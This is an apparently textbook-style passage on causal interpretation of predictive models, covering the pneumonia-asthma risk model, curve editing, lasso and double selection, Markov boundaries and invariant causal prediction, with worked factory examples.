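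Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM of the same design as the EBM to records of 14,199 patients from that project, 10.86% of whom had died. With 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features, it scored 0.857, slightly ahead of random forests at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. It also gave asthma a negative risk score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and the researchers suspected the same explanation, that these patients got care earlier or got more of it.

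The asthma pattern may not be a spurious correlation by the definition used here, though people often cite it as one. If asthma led doctors to give intensive care and the care prevented deaths, then asthma did lower the risk of death, with treatment as the mediator. But the hospital wants to use the prediction to decide on treatment. For that, it needs to know each patient's risk if sent home, whereas the records show the risk under the doctors' existing practice. Caruana similarly argues in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017) that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under usual care, but dangerous for deciding admissions.

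### Delete the feature, edit its curve or record the treatment

Deleting the asthma column can leave part of its effect in the model, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features and both are likely to be more common in people with asthma. Suppose, as an invented example, that asthma lowers the risk score by 0.4, and that half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with a tenth of the others. The difference in asthma rates is 0.4, so after deletion and retraining, the score for wheezing falls by roughly 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Asthmatic patients who wheeze still get a score that is too low, and patients who wheeze for other reasons now do too. Caruana and colleagues did not retrain their model without asthma, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the effect would move to other features.

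*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) compares two ways of removing sex from a model of simulated salaries. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each weekly hour added one unit of salary, and men received 20 extra units for being men. Boosted trees trained on sex and hours predicted a median gap of 29.79 units between men and women. Retraining without sex left the gap at 29.79, because hours nearly identified a person's sex. Removing every term that involved sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours accounts for. Sex confounds hours and salary in this simulation, so retraining without it distorts the fitted curve for hours, while removing its terms after training leaves that curve intact. The simulation is an extreme case. In real income data,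 the gap in predictions was 0.13 with the full model, 0.07 after retraining without sex, and 0.05 after removing its terms.

Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose there is a single training example in which one real cause and two spurious features all equal 1 and the outcome is 2. Any three weights that add up to 2 fit this example, and their sum of squares is smallest when each is 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the other two weights to 1 each, including the weight on the remaining spurious feature. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a network that predicted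 whether someone was wearing lipstick became more sensitive to earrings after the researchers removed hair colour.

It is hard to know when to stop removing features, because each removal can change the importance of those that remain. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes developers who removed features associated with race or ethnicity from a model for police patrols, going from 20 features to 14 and then 13 and retraining each time. They had worried that these changes in importance might make the process endless. Some of the change is simply arithmetic, since they measured each feature's importance relative to the others.

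Caruana and colleagues preferred to edit the curve. After training, they could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. The wheezing curve, which the model learned with asthma as an input, also stays the same. Any terms for pairs that include asthma need the same edit.

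Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, turned this into a program, GAM Changer, in which users select part of a curve and flatten, smooth or delete it. Working with a physician, they loaded the pneumonia model and removed the effect of asthma. They call the edit conservative and say that only further experiments could show whether it goes far enough. It probably does not, since Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatic patients have a much higher risk without hospital treatment. The edited model treats asthma as neutral because its effect was set to zero by hand, and the records contain few untreated asthmatic patients from whom to estimate the actual effect.

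Test accuracy also can't show how far to edit a model, because the test patients received the same selective care as the training patients. The same team also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, because the model had given them about the same risk as people 30 years younger. Measured accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the predictions for two of the 28 affected patients in the sample changed from correct to false alarms. If those two patients survived because they got good care, the physicians wanted the model to flag them as high-risk.

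The remaining option is to add treatment variables, above all whether the patient went to intensive care, which none of the 46 features records. A model could then compare asthmatic patients with others who had the same care, and staff could enter "no intensive care" for everyone to predict what would happen at home. This option comes closest to answering the hospital's question, and it would probably improve the fit. But if nearly all asthmatic patients went to intensive care, the prediction for one who did not is an extrapolation. Intensive care is also a collider as well as a mediator, because doctors send patients there for asthma or because they are gravely ill. Among patients in intensive care, those with asthma may therefore be less ill than the rest, so asthma could still look protective. To correct for this, the model would have to include good measures of how ill each patient was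 on arrival.

If a hospital has only its existing records, editing a feature's curve is better than deleting the feature, because editing leaves the other curves unchanged and people can inspect the change. Treatment data would help more, if the hospital also records severity well.

### A renewal model with known effects

Nobody knows the true effect of asthma in the pneumonia data. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the documentation for the SHAP software, avoids this problem by using simulated data. In its example, a company wants to know why customers renew a subscription and has recorded eight features for 10,000 simulated customers. Renewal also depends on how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into, but the model is not given these two variables.

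They train boosted trees with XGBoost and plot each feature's SHAP values against its true effect. XGBoost is normally a black box, but here each path through a tree uses at most two features, so the model is a sum of terms for single features and pairs, like an EBM.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect in the model | Reason for the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Hidden product need | Some form of randomisation |
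| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Hidden product need | Some form of randomisation |
| Ad spending | None | Positive | Overlap with usage and last upgrade | Double machine learning |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Other features carry part of the effect | A model with sales calls alone |
| Economy | Positive | About right | – | None needed |

The model estimates the economy's effect correctly because the economy varies independently of the other features and of the hidden variables. It gets the effect of discounts wrong because sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less and are likely to leave anyway. Bug reports are associated with renewal because customers who need the product use it more, encounter and report more bugs, and then renew. A company that read the curves as causal effects would wrongly conclude that smaller discounts and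 more bugs increase renewals.

Ad spending has no hidden confounder. The company spends more on customers who use the product often or upgraded recently, and both factors raise renewals. Both are in the data, so a correctly specified linear model with enough data would give ad spending a weight near zero. XGBoost favours simple models, so it can use ad spending, which summarises both factors, in their place. Including the confounders is therefore not enough if the training procedure can produce a model that relies on a proxy instead.

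For ad spending, Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which separates adjustment for confounders from prediction. It trains one model to predict ad spending from the possible confounders and another to predict renewal from the same variables, then tests whether the two models' prediction errors are related. If ads work, customers who got more advertising than predicted from their usage and upgrades should also renew more than predicted. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the estimated effect was large and negative even after adjusting for every other recorded feature, because the method can't adjust for product need. In that case, they suggest a randomised experiment or a natural source of partial randomness, such as a discount rule with a sharp cut-off.

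Sales calls raise renewals partly by leading to further interactions with the customer, which are a separate feature. Dillon and colleagues write that removing interactions would let the model capture the full effect of a call. Their causal graph suggests that this isn't enough, because calls also increase product need, which affects usage, discounts and bug reports, and these would all still be in the model. The model they fit contains only sales calls. It comes closer to the true effect because the simulation assigns calls at random, so their effect can be estimated without adjusting for other features.

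When an analyst is unsure whether to adjust for a feature, the article recommends doing so. It argues that adjusting for too many features tends to hide or split real effects, whereas adjusting for too few produces spurious ones. This holds for mediators, but adjusting for a collider, such as the forecast of delay, can also produce a spurious effect.

### Only plausible causes, or everything?

Caruana uses the pneumonia case to argue for a general policy of keeping suspicious features in the model during training, inspecting the curves, and removing the bias afterwards. If the builder deletes those features first, nobody can see the problem, and it becomes harder to correct. He also argues that people don't need to know in advance what to look for, because the curves will surprise them.

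The opposite advice is to include only plausible causes of the outcome as features. This excludes the hall temperature and most other leakage, and it meets one of the conditions in the proof by Cheng and colleagues, that no feature is an effect of the outcome. It also leaves fewer columns to which the model can wrongly attribute a real cause's effect. But asthma is a plausible cause of death from pneumonia, and discounts and advertising are plausible causes of renewal, so all three would pass this filter even though models gave them misleading effects. The filter would also exclude the order-form estimate of batch size, which causes nothing in the factory but makes the weight on workers more accurate.

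Inspection can miss errors that look plausible, because people investigate what looks odd. In the renewal example, the discount and bug curves prompted questions because they sloped the wrong way. Dillon and colleagues point out that the finding that advertising increases renewals seems plausible, so the company might have discovered the mistake only after spending the money. Large models also contain too many curves to check. Caruana and colleagues fitted a second model to 3,956 features to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days. They did not present the whole model, but showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients.

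Some practitioners inspect a model before deleting features from it. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists. One removed features whose curves looked wrong, after discussing them with experts, and another worked with a legal compliance team that decided which features to exclude after seeing the model's behaviour. These practitioners get the warning that Caruana wants, but retraining without the features can then move their effect to where it is harder to see.

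Including every available feature in a model is a good way to find oddities in the data, provided that leaked columns are removed before anyone relies on the model's accuracy. To estimate the effect of one particular feature, neither the full list nor a list of plausible causes is right, because the feature needs its own adjustment set. That set may include proxies that cause nothing, and it must leave out any causes of the outcome through which the feature acts.

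### Whether a test can validate the variables

A more sceptical argument applies to both policies. Causal methods start from a list of variables that people have drawn up, and they can only test hypotheses about variables on that list. Algorithms that construct variables from the data also depend on human choices, since someone chose the data and the properties that the variables must have. On this view, the choice of variables is a judgement that no formal test can validate, and people can only state it openly and check examples by eye.

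The renewal simulation supports the argument in one respect, because nothing in the eight recorded columns shows that product need exists. Discounts and bug reports look fairly independent of the other features, which might reassure an analyst. In the story, business partners who know how the sales staff behave supply the explanation.

People who have seen a variable's curve also disagree about how the variable should affect a model's predictions. Wang and colleagues showed their seven data scientists a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of them thought the pattern made sense, since people with no debts may have little experience of loans. Two of the five flattened it anyway, one because other features would account for inexperience and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another was unwilling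 to change it without asking finance experts. One participant worried about the freedom that editing allows: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Measuring accuracy could not resolve the disagreement, which was partly about what a lender ought to do.

Evidence can still bear on the choice of inputs. The pneumonia data include a column for heart rate, and its curve had a strange shape that did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120. Caruana and colleagues checked the recorded values and found that no patient had a rate in that range. For 91% of patients the value was 0, apparently because the hospitals had entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. The researchers could also compare two definitions of the same variable. Medical experts in the original project had divided age into ten ranges and grouped the other continuous measurements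 similarly, and a GAM trained on these ranges scored about 0.01 lower than one trained on the original numbers.

An experiment can also give causal grounds for rejecting a variable. If a factory adds ten operators to some batches and ten cleaners to others, and energy use rises only with the extra operators, then "number of workers" has no single effect and the manager should split it. The experiment does not show that "number of operators" has a single effect, because operators on old and new machines may differ too. Each test compares only the definitions that someone has thought of, so no test can show that a list of variables is complete. How finely to split a variable depends on what the manager can do. If the factory hires through an agency that always sends operators and cleaners in the same proportion, then hiring ten workers from that agency is a well-defined intervention, and the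 factory can measure its effect without separating the two.

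## Why automatic feature selection depends on the data distribution

After people list the candidate features, an algorithm often selects which ones the model will use. It uses only the records, with no information about how the factory or hospital that produced them runs. The same algorithm can select different features when given records from another hospital or year, even if the causes of the outcome are the same.

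### How three common methods choose

The simplest method, correlation ranking, sorts features by the size of their correlation with the outcome and keeps the top few. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) describes a common variant that ranks by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Correlation ranking scores each feature alone, so it may keep two near-copies of the same measurement. It also discards a pure suppressor, which has no correlation with the outcome. Later variants lower a feature's score for overlap with features already chosen, or raise it for information the feature adds in combination with others.

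Stepwise selection refits the model at each step. The forward version starts with no features, tries adding each candidate, and keeps the one that reduces the error most. It repeats this with the remaining candidates until none improves the fit by more than a set amount, such as the threshold of a significance test. The backward version starts with every feature and removes the least useful one at each step. In the earlier suppressor example, forward selection adds x₁ first, because the suppressor x₂ explains nothing by itself, and then adds x₂.

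The lasso chooses features and weights together. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, give its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to find the weights b that minimise

average of (y − b₁x₁ − … − bₚxₚ)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

The average is the ordinary squared error, and λ is the penalty per unit of weight. This penalty leaves many weights at exactly zero. Suppose a feature's weight is currently zero, and let c be the feature's covariance with whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. A small weight in the right direction lowers the squared error by 2|c| per unit of weight and adds λ per unit to the penalty. If 2|c| is less than λ, the weight stays at zero. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data for many values of λ and keeping the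 value whose model best predicts the rest.

For linear models, all three methods use only the variances and covariances of the columns, together with the sample size or a setting such as λ. The chosen set therefore depends on how the features and the outcome vary together, which is their joint distribution. Nothing in the calculation indicates which variable causes which.

The lasso's choice also depends on how people code the columns. A batch size in tonnes needs a weight a thousand times larger than the same size in kilograms, so its penalty is a thousand times larger. Analysts usually prevent this by rescaling every column to variance 1, which makes the penalty on each feature depend on how much it varies in their particular data. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, point out that redundant columns can also affect a lasso. If a model already has a column for each American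 state, adding columns for the four census regions gives an ordinary regression no new information. A lasso may predict better with them, because one weight on a region can replace separate weights on many states.

### The same mechanism in two factories

Suppose two factories run batches of a single size, so energy use y depends only on the number of workers x and some noise e. The energy heats the hall, whose temperature s also depends on draughts and the weather, u:

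y = x + e, s = y + u

Both x and e have variance 1, u has variance v, and the three are independent. One factory has an insulated hall with v = 0.25, and the other has a draughty hall with v = 4. In both factories, each additional worker adds 1 unit of energy use, and heating the hall adds nothing.

Once x is known, only e is left to predict, and s − x equals e + u. Since e accounts for 1/(1 + v) of the variance of s − x, the best estimate of e is that fraction of s − x. The best prediction is therefore x + (s − x)/(1 + v), which puts a weight of v/(1 + v) on x and 1/(1 + v) on s.

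| | Insulated hall (v = 0.25) | Draughty hall (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of adding a worker | 1 | 1 |
| Best weight on workers | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best weight on temperature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correlation of workers with energy use | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of temperature with energy use | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Choice if only one feature is allowed | Temperature | Workers |
| Squared error of the model fitted in the insulated hall | 0.2 | 2.6 |
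| Squared error of a model with workers alone | 1 | 1 |

Correlation ranking and forward selection both pick temperature first in the insulated hall and workers first in the draughty one. The feature most correlated with energy use changes at v = 2. With all columns rescaled to variance 1 and λ = 1, the lasso keeps only temperature in the insulated hall and only workers in the draughty one. A reader who took the selected feature as the main cause of energy use would be right in one factory and wrong in the other, although the same equation determines energy use in both.

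The model from the insulated hall also predicts badly in the other factory. Its prediction of 0.2x + 0.8s misses y by 0.8u − 0.2e, which has a variance of 0.64v + 0.04. That is 0.2 in the insulated hall, where v = 0.25, and 2.6 in the other factory, where v = 4. Always guessing the average would give an error of only 2. Testing the model on new batches from the insulated hall would not reveal this weakness, because the error there is 0.2. Temperature is the better choice for someone who only wants predictions in that hall and can read the thermometer in time.

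Different mechanisms can also lead to the same selection. In another factory, temperature might drive energy use, and energy use might determine staffing. If the variables all follow bell curves, this factory could have exactly the same variances and correlations as the first. All three methods would then select the same features as before, even though temperature is now a cause of energy use and the number of workers is an effect of it.

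A larger sample would make the choice of features more stable, up to a point. With unlimited data and no penalty or limit on the number of features, a good selector would keep both x and s in each factory, and only their weights would differ between factories. These two features make up the Markov boundary of y, the smallest set of features that makes all others redundant for predicting it. A Markov boundary consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Yu and colleagues show that it is the ideal target of both ordinary selection methods and methods based on causal graphs. A feature in the Markov boundary is therefore not necessarily a cause of the outcome. In their example, the Markov boundary of lung cancer contains smoking and genetics, which are causes, but also coughing and fatigue, which are effects, and allergy, which is another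 cause of coughing.

Practical methods don't always reach even this target. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, warn that the lasso and tree-based models follow each feature's own correlation with the outcome, so the features they keep may leave out useful information. This slightly oversimplifies the lasso, which after its first choice responds to what the model has not yet explained, but the lasso can still leave out useful information. Their theory assumes that the training and test data share one causal graph, which keeps the boundary the same. The two factories share a causal graph, but the model still fails when it moves between them because the weights have changed.

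### Different samples from the same population

The selected features can also change when only the sample changes. At v = 2, workers and temperature are equally correlated with energy use, so a one-feature selector picks each in half of all samples, regardless of sample size.

Mullainathan and Spiess found the same kind of instability in real data. They predicted the logarithm of house value for 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, using 150 variables. They randomly divided the homes into ten parts of about 5,000 each and ran the lasso separately on each part. Each run left more than half the variables unused, but which ones differed between runs, with few stable patterns. Prediction accuracy stayed roughly the same across runs.

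The lasso selected different features across the ten runs because the features were correlated. The number of rooms and the floor area, for example, are close substitutes for predicting a price, so small accidents of sampling decide which one the lasso keeps. They kept λ fixed and drew all ten parts at random from the same data, which rules out changes in the penalty or differences between housing markets as the cause. In their main analysis, the lasso did not use the number of dining rooms. This doesn't show that dining rooms have no effect on house prices, because another random sample of similar homes might have led the lasso to select that feature.

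An ordinary regression on all the variables would show the same uncertainty as large standard errors on the weights for rooms and floor area. A lasso usually comes without standard errors, so readers see a short, definite list of features. Mullainathan and Spiess cite a theorem that the lasso finds the right features in large samples if, roughly, no irrelevant feature is more than weakly related to the relevant ones. They consider this condition unrealistic for house prices.

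### Ordinary confidence intervals after selection

An analyst might refit the selected features with ordinary regression to get the missing standard errors. But the usual 95% confidence interval assumes that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. If the analyst used the same data to select the features, the interval can be far too narrow and centred in the wrong place.

Suppose a factory has records of 100 batches. Batch size z has variance 1, and the number of workers x equals z plus noise of variance 0.25. Energy use is x + 0.3z plus separate noise of variance 1. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of an additional worker on energy use fits a model with both features, drops batch size if its weight is not significant at the 5% level, and reports the usual confidence interval from whichever model remains.

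Since x and z move closely together, the data reveal little about their separate effects, and the standard error of the weight on z is about 0.22. The test therefore drops z in about 73% of samples. The weight on x then averages 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, by the omitted-variable formula. Its standard error is only about 0.09, so the interval usually misses the true value of 1. In the other 27% of samples, z usually stays because chance has made its weight too large, which lowers the average weight on x to about 0.78. The distribution of estimates therefore has two peaks, one on each side of 1, and the reported interval contains the true value in only about 42% of samples. Always keeping z would restore 95% coverage, but the interval would be more than twice as wide as when only x is used.

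Belloni and colleagues found the same two humps in a simulation with 100 observations and 200 candidate controls (features included only to remove confounding). They selected features by running the lasso on the outcome, always keeping the feature of interest (the treatment). They then refitted the selected features by ordinary regression and tested whether the treatment effect equalled its true value. A correct test at the 5% level would reject the true value 5% of the time. The table shows the results for this single selection and for double selection, which they propose instead.

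| Variance in the treatment explained by the controls | Variance in the outcome explained by the controls | Rejections after single selection | Rejections after double selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20.5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 98.7% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

Where the controls explain none of the outcome, they still confound the treatment, because their direct effect on the outcome cancels their effect through the treatment. The 98.7% comes from this rather special case, but single selection does almost as badly without the cancellation, at 97.4%, as long as the controls strongly predict the treatment.

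With enough data, the test would detect any one control with a fixed effect, which would solve the problem for that control. But at every sample size, some effects are small enough for the test to miss and still large enough to distort the interval. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen's *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) shows, in a case with a single control, that the estimate does not follow a bell curve even in very large samples.

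### Double selection

Double selection adds a search for controls that predict the treatment, and has three steps:

1. Run the lasso to predict the treatment from the candidate controls, and note which ones it keeps.
2. Run it again to predict the outcome from the candidate controls, without the treatment.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every control that either lasso kept, without a penalty, and compute the usual interval for the treatment.

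Analysts can also add controls that they consider important on other grounds.

The omitted-variable formula explains why this helps. Leaving out a control shifts the treatment's weight by γδ, where γ is the control's effect on the outcome and δ depends on its association with the treatment. Single selection tends to drop a control with a small γ even if δ is large, whereas double selection drops a control only if its associations with both the treatment and the outcome are weak. In a sample of 100, weak might mean that γ and δ are each about 0.1. Dropping the control would then shift the weight by about 0.01, which is small compared with a typical standard error of 0.1. In the factory with 100 batches, batch size correlates with the number of workers at 0.89, so the first lasso would nearly always keep batch size.

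The method does not require the lasso. *Estimation and Inference of Treatment Effects with L₂-Boosting in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) uses boosting to select the controls instead, and explains that the additional regression protects against moderate selection errors.

Belloni and colleagues also applied double selection to John Donohue and Steven Levitt's disputed 2001 claim that higher abortion rates in American states led to lower crime years later. Donohue and Levitt had chosen eight control variables themselves. Belloni and colleagues expanded the list to 251 candidates, including squared terms, interactions and each state's initial conditions, for 576 observations. With controls like the original ones, the estimate for violent crime was −0.152, with a standard error of 0.034. Including all 251 gave 0.294 with a standard error of 0.472, which is too imprecise to be useful. Double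 selection kept 11 controls and gave −0.087 with a standard error of 0.181. The estimate for property crime stayed close to the original but became less precise.

For violent crime, ten of the controls came from the lasso that predicted the abortion rate and one from the lasso that predicted crime. For murder, all eight came from the abortion equation. An algorithm that looked only for predictors of crime would have missed them. A key control was the state's initial abortion rate, which was not in the original list. Belloni and colleagues conclude that the original estimate depends on assuming that no lasting difference between states, related to their initial abortion rates, affects the trends in both abortion and crime. They do not conclude that abortion has no effect on crime. Automatic selection exposed a causal assumption that two experts had made when they chose their controls by hand.

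The method's guarantees require that the candidate list contain enough variables to remove all confounding. They also require that a fairly small number of those variables be nearly sufficient to predict both the treatment and the outcome, a condition Belloni and colleagues call approximate sparsity. In their basic model, they also assume that each unit of treatment changes the outcome by the same amount, whatever the values of the controls.

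People must also keep effects of the treatment or the outcome off the list of candidate controls. In the insulated hall, if the treatment is the number of workers and temperature is a candidate control, both lassos can select temperature because it is correlated with staffing and energy use. The final regression would then give workers a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, with a confidence interval that is valid but for the wrong quantity. Even when all the assumptions hold, only the treatment's weight can be interpreted causally, and reading the controls' weights as effects would be the Table 2 fallacy.

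The guarantees are also for large samples, and Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) show in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* that the sample can need to be very large. In their simulations, both lassos could miss relevant controls and leave a substantial bias even with 10,000 observations and 4,000 candidate controls, only five of which mattered. The lasso tends to miss a control when its weight multiplied by its standard deviation is small compared with the noise. It might miss a column for night shifts, for example, if only one batch in a hundred runs at night. Rescaling the column does not help, because the weight shrinks as the standard deviation grows. Wüthrich and Zhu also compared estimates from subsamples with the full-data estimate in two real datasets, one on retirement savings and the other on the racial gap in test scores. They found substantial biases even when the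 subsamples had far more observations than candidate controls.

A smaller penalty keeps more controls, but Wüthrich and Zhu found that it can also cause substantial bias, and they offer no simple rule for choosing the penalty. They suggest checking whether the estimate stays similar under a larger penalty than the theory recommends, and adding controls that prior knowledge points to. If there are fewer candidate controls than observations, they recommend considering an ordinary regression on all the candidates, with standard errors designed for many controls. In their simulations, this regression was unbiased and its intervals were accurate, though somewhat wider. A factory with 40 columns of data and thousands of batches may therefore have no statistical reason to let an algorithm choose the controls.

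### Whether dependence on the distribution rules out a causal reading

A critic could argue from these results that no automatically selected model can be read causally. On this argument, a causal effect is a property of the mechanism that produces the outcome, but automatic selection depends on the distribution of the data, which can change while the mechanism stays the same.

The argument is right that selecting a feature for its predictive value doesn't show that the feature is a cause, and that leaving a feature out doesn't show that it has no effect. The two halls are a counterexample to both inferences. The fitted weights in the two halls are no better as estimates of an effect, because they are 0.2 and 0.8, while an additional worker adds 1 unit of energy use.

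But the conclusion does not follow for every selected model, because an unreliable selection method can still pick a good set of features. In the factory example, where batch size confounds the effect of workers, suppose that batch size influences staffing only through a schedule that the planner writes. Holding either batch size or the schedule fixed then removes the confounding. An algorithm might select workers and batch size in one sample, and workers and the schedule in another. After an ordinary refit on a large sample, both models would give workers a weight of about 1, because each contains a valid adjustment set for workers.

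The causal interpretation in this example depends on knowing how the planner makes the schedule. No selection algorithm can supply that knowledge, and we still need it even if the algorithm selects the same features in every sample. In the insulated hall, a one-feature selector would choose temperature in nearly every large sample, and temperature would be the wrong choice each time. We should therefore check whether a selected model's features contain an adjustment set for the effect in question and exclude variables that would bias the estimate. The same check applies to features chosen by hand.

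Random assignment removes much of the difficulty. If a factory decides by lottery how many workers each batch gets, staffing is unrelated to batch size, the weather and everything else settled before the lottery. Then δ in the omitted-variable formula is zero, so the weight on workers estimates the same effect whichever of these features an algorithm keeps or drops. This fits the simulations by Belloni and colleagues, in which single selection reliably avoided bias and false rejections only when the controls were unrelated to the treatment.

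But randomisation does not protect against features that come after the treatment. In the two halls, nothing influences the number of workers, so the factories might as well have assigned it by lottery. Yet in the insulated hall, the weight on workers falls from 1 to 0.2 when temperature is added to the model. Even in a perfect experiment, someone therefore has to remove variables that come after the treatment from the list before selection begins.

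The argument also assumes that a genuine causal quantity would be the same in every distribution, but average causal effects can vary with the distribution. Suppose an additional worker adds 1 unit of energy use on new machines and 3 units on old ones. In a factory where 20% of batches run on old machines, the average effect is 1.4 units, and where 80% do, it is 2.6. Each figure is the correct average effect of adding a worker to every batch in that factory, but would be wrong for the other factory, even though the machines work the same way in both.

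A weight that changes between factories may therefore still reflect a causal effect, depending on why it changes. If the analyst compares batches on the same type of machine, the effects of 1 and 3 reappear in both factories. But when the analyst compares batches with the same number of workers in the two halls, the weights on temperature stay at 0.8 and 0.2. A stable weight doesn't prove causation either. Without batch size, the weight on workers in the original factory model is 2 instead of 1, and it would be 2 in every factory that staffs its batches the same way. Methods that select features for stability across environments therefore need environments that differ in ways that would expose such a confounder.

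## Selecting features by causal criteria, and how well it works

Some selection methods use causal criteria to decide which features a model keeps. To judge these methods, it helps to check whether the model transfers, meaning that it predicts about as well in a new factory or hospital as in the one that supplied its training data. It also helps to check whether the model's weights match true effects, so that a manager who acts on a weight gets the change that the weight implies.

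The answers can differ. The factory model without batch size transfers to any factory that staffs its batches the same way, but it overstates the effect of adding a worker. Conversely, an average effect that is correct in one factory can be wrong in another with more old machines.

### What a perfect Markov boundary contains

Even an algorithm that finds an outcome's Markov boundary without error will select effects of the outcome. The causes never fully explain the outcome, and its effects contain information about the part the causes leave unexplained. This is why, in the two halls, the temperature s improves predictions of energy use y even when the model already includes the number of workers x.

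The boundary also includes the other causes of those effects. Suppose the factory measures draughts, and the temperature equals energy use plus the draught reading plus a remainder with variance 0.25. The draught reading is a suppressor: it is unrelated to energy use, but subtracting it from the temperature makes the temperature as informative as in the insulated hall. The best weights are then 0.2 on workers, 0.8 on temperature and −0.8 on draughts. All three features belong to the boundary, but workers, the only cause of energy use among them, has the smallest weight in absolute value.

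Some causes fall outside the boundary. If batch size affected energy use only by determining the number of workers, it would add nothing to a prediction that already used the number of workers. The boundary would exclude batch size, even though increasing it would still raise energy use.

### How much the true boundary improves prediction

The boundary is meant for prediction, and Wan and colleagues tested how much it helps. They built SCM3K, a set of 3,450 synthetic tasks, each with 1,000 rows of data and between 40 and 1,000 features. They generated every task from a known causal graph, so they knew each true boundary. They trained six kinds of model, once on all the features and once on the boundary alone, and compared the errors on test data.

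| Model | Median reduction in error from using the true boundary |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (shrinks weights but keeps every feature) | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL (pre-trained on synthetic tables) | 18% |
| TabPFN (pre-trained on synthetic tables) | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| Lasso | 2% |

The lasso and XGBoost gain little because they already leave out many features. Ridge regression estimates a weight for every column, and each estimate adds error. For an ordinary regression with p features and n rows, Wan and colleagues give the added squared error as σ²p/(n − p − 1), where σ² is the error of a perfect model. With 1,000 rows and 400 features, the error is 67% above the minimum. If only 40 of those features are in the boundary, a regression on those 40 has an error 4% above the minimum. With fewer than 200 features, the gain in their tests was small.

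In practice, analysts don't know the true boundary and have to estimate it. Wan and colleagues ran three established algorithms to do this, and the estimated sets rarely beat the full list of features, partly because of computing time. GES, which searches over whole causal graphs, finished 9.4% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB search only around the outcome, but they reached their limit at about 200 features, below the range where the boundary helps most.

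The algorithms also tended to make the more harmful mistake, which is leaving out features that belong to the boundary. More data can't remove the error this causes. In the insulated hall, dropping temperature raises the squared error from 0.2 to 1, while adding an irrelevant column to a model fitted on 1,000 batches raises it by only about 0.0002. Measures of how well an algorithm recovers a graph usually count these two mistakes equally. Wan and colleagues estimate that a selected set must contain roughly 80% of the true boundary before TabPFN predicts better with it than with every feature. None of the three algorithms averaged that much at any size. With 100 features, HITON-MB found 18% of the boundary, and its selection never improved TabPFN's predictions.

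The one clear exception was Grow-Shrink with 200 features, which improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks and XGBoost in 77.9%, but TabPFN in only 37.4%. An estimated boundary can therefore be worth trying with a model that doesn't select features itself. All of this evidence comes from simulations with numerical outcomes, where the training and test data in each task come from the same population. The simulations measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether such a model would stay accurate in a different population or whether its weights are causal effects.

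### Invariant causal prediction

A different approach uses data from several environments to look for causes directly. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, start from the idea that a model based on an outcome's direct causes should go on working when something changes the features, because the mechanism that produces the outcome has stayed the same. Models based on other features may break. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), searches for the models that hold up:

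1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome has the same relation to those features in every environment. In a linear model, both the weights and the spread of the errors must match.
3. Accept the sets that pass, and return only the features that belong to all of them.

The set of direct causes should be among those accepted, so a feature that appears in every accepted set must be a direct cause. If the test wrongly rejects a stable set 5% of the time, this conclusion holds with at least 95% probability. This reasoning assumes that the environment affects the outcome only through the recorded features, and that no hidden variable influences both those features and the outcome.

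The result depends on what differs between environments. The table illustrates this, for unlimited data, by comparing the insulated hall, where the temperature noise has variance v = 0.25, with two versions of the draughty hall, where v = 4. "Error" is the variance in energy use that the model leaves unexplained.

| Feature set | Insulated hall | Draughty hall, variance of x still 1 | Draughty hall, variance of x now 4 |
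|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error 2 | Error 2: passes | Error 5: fails |
| Workers | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1: passes | Weight 1, error 1: passes |
| Temperature | Weight 0.89, error 0.22 | Weight 0.33, error 1.33: fails | Weight 0.56, error 2.22: fails |
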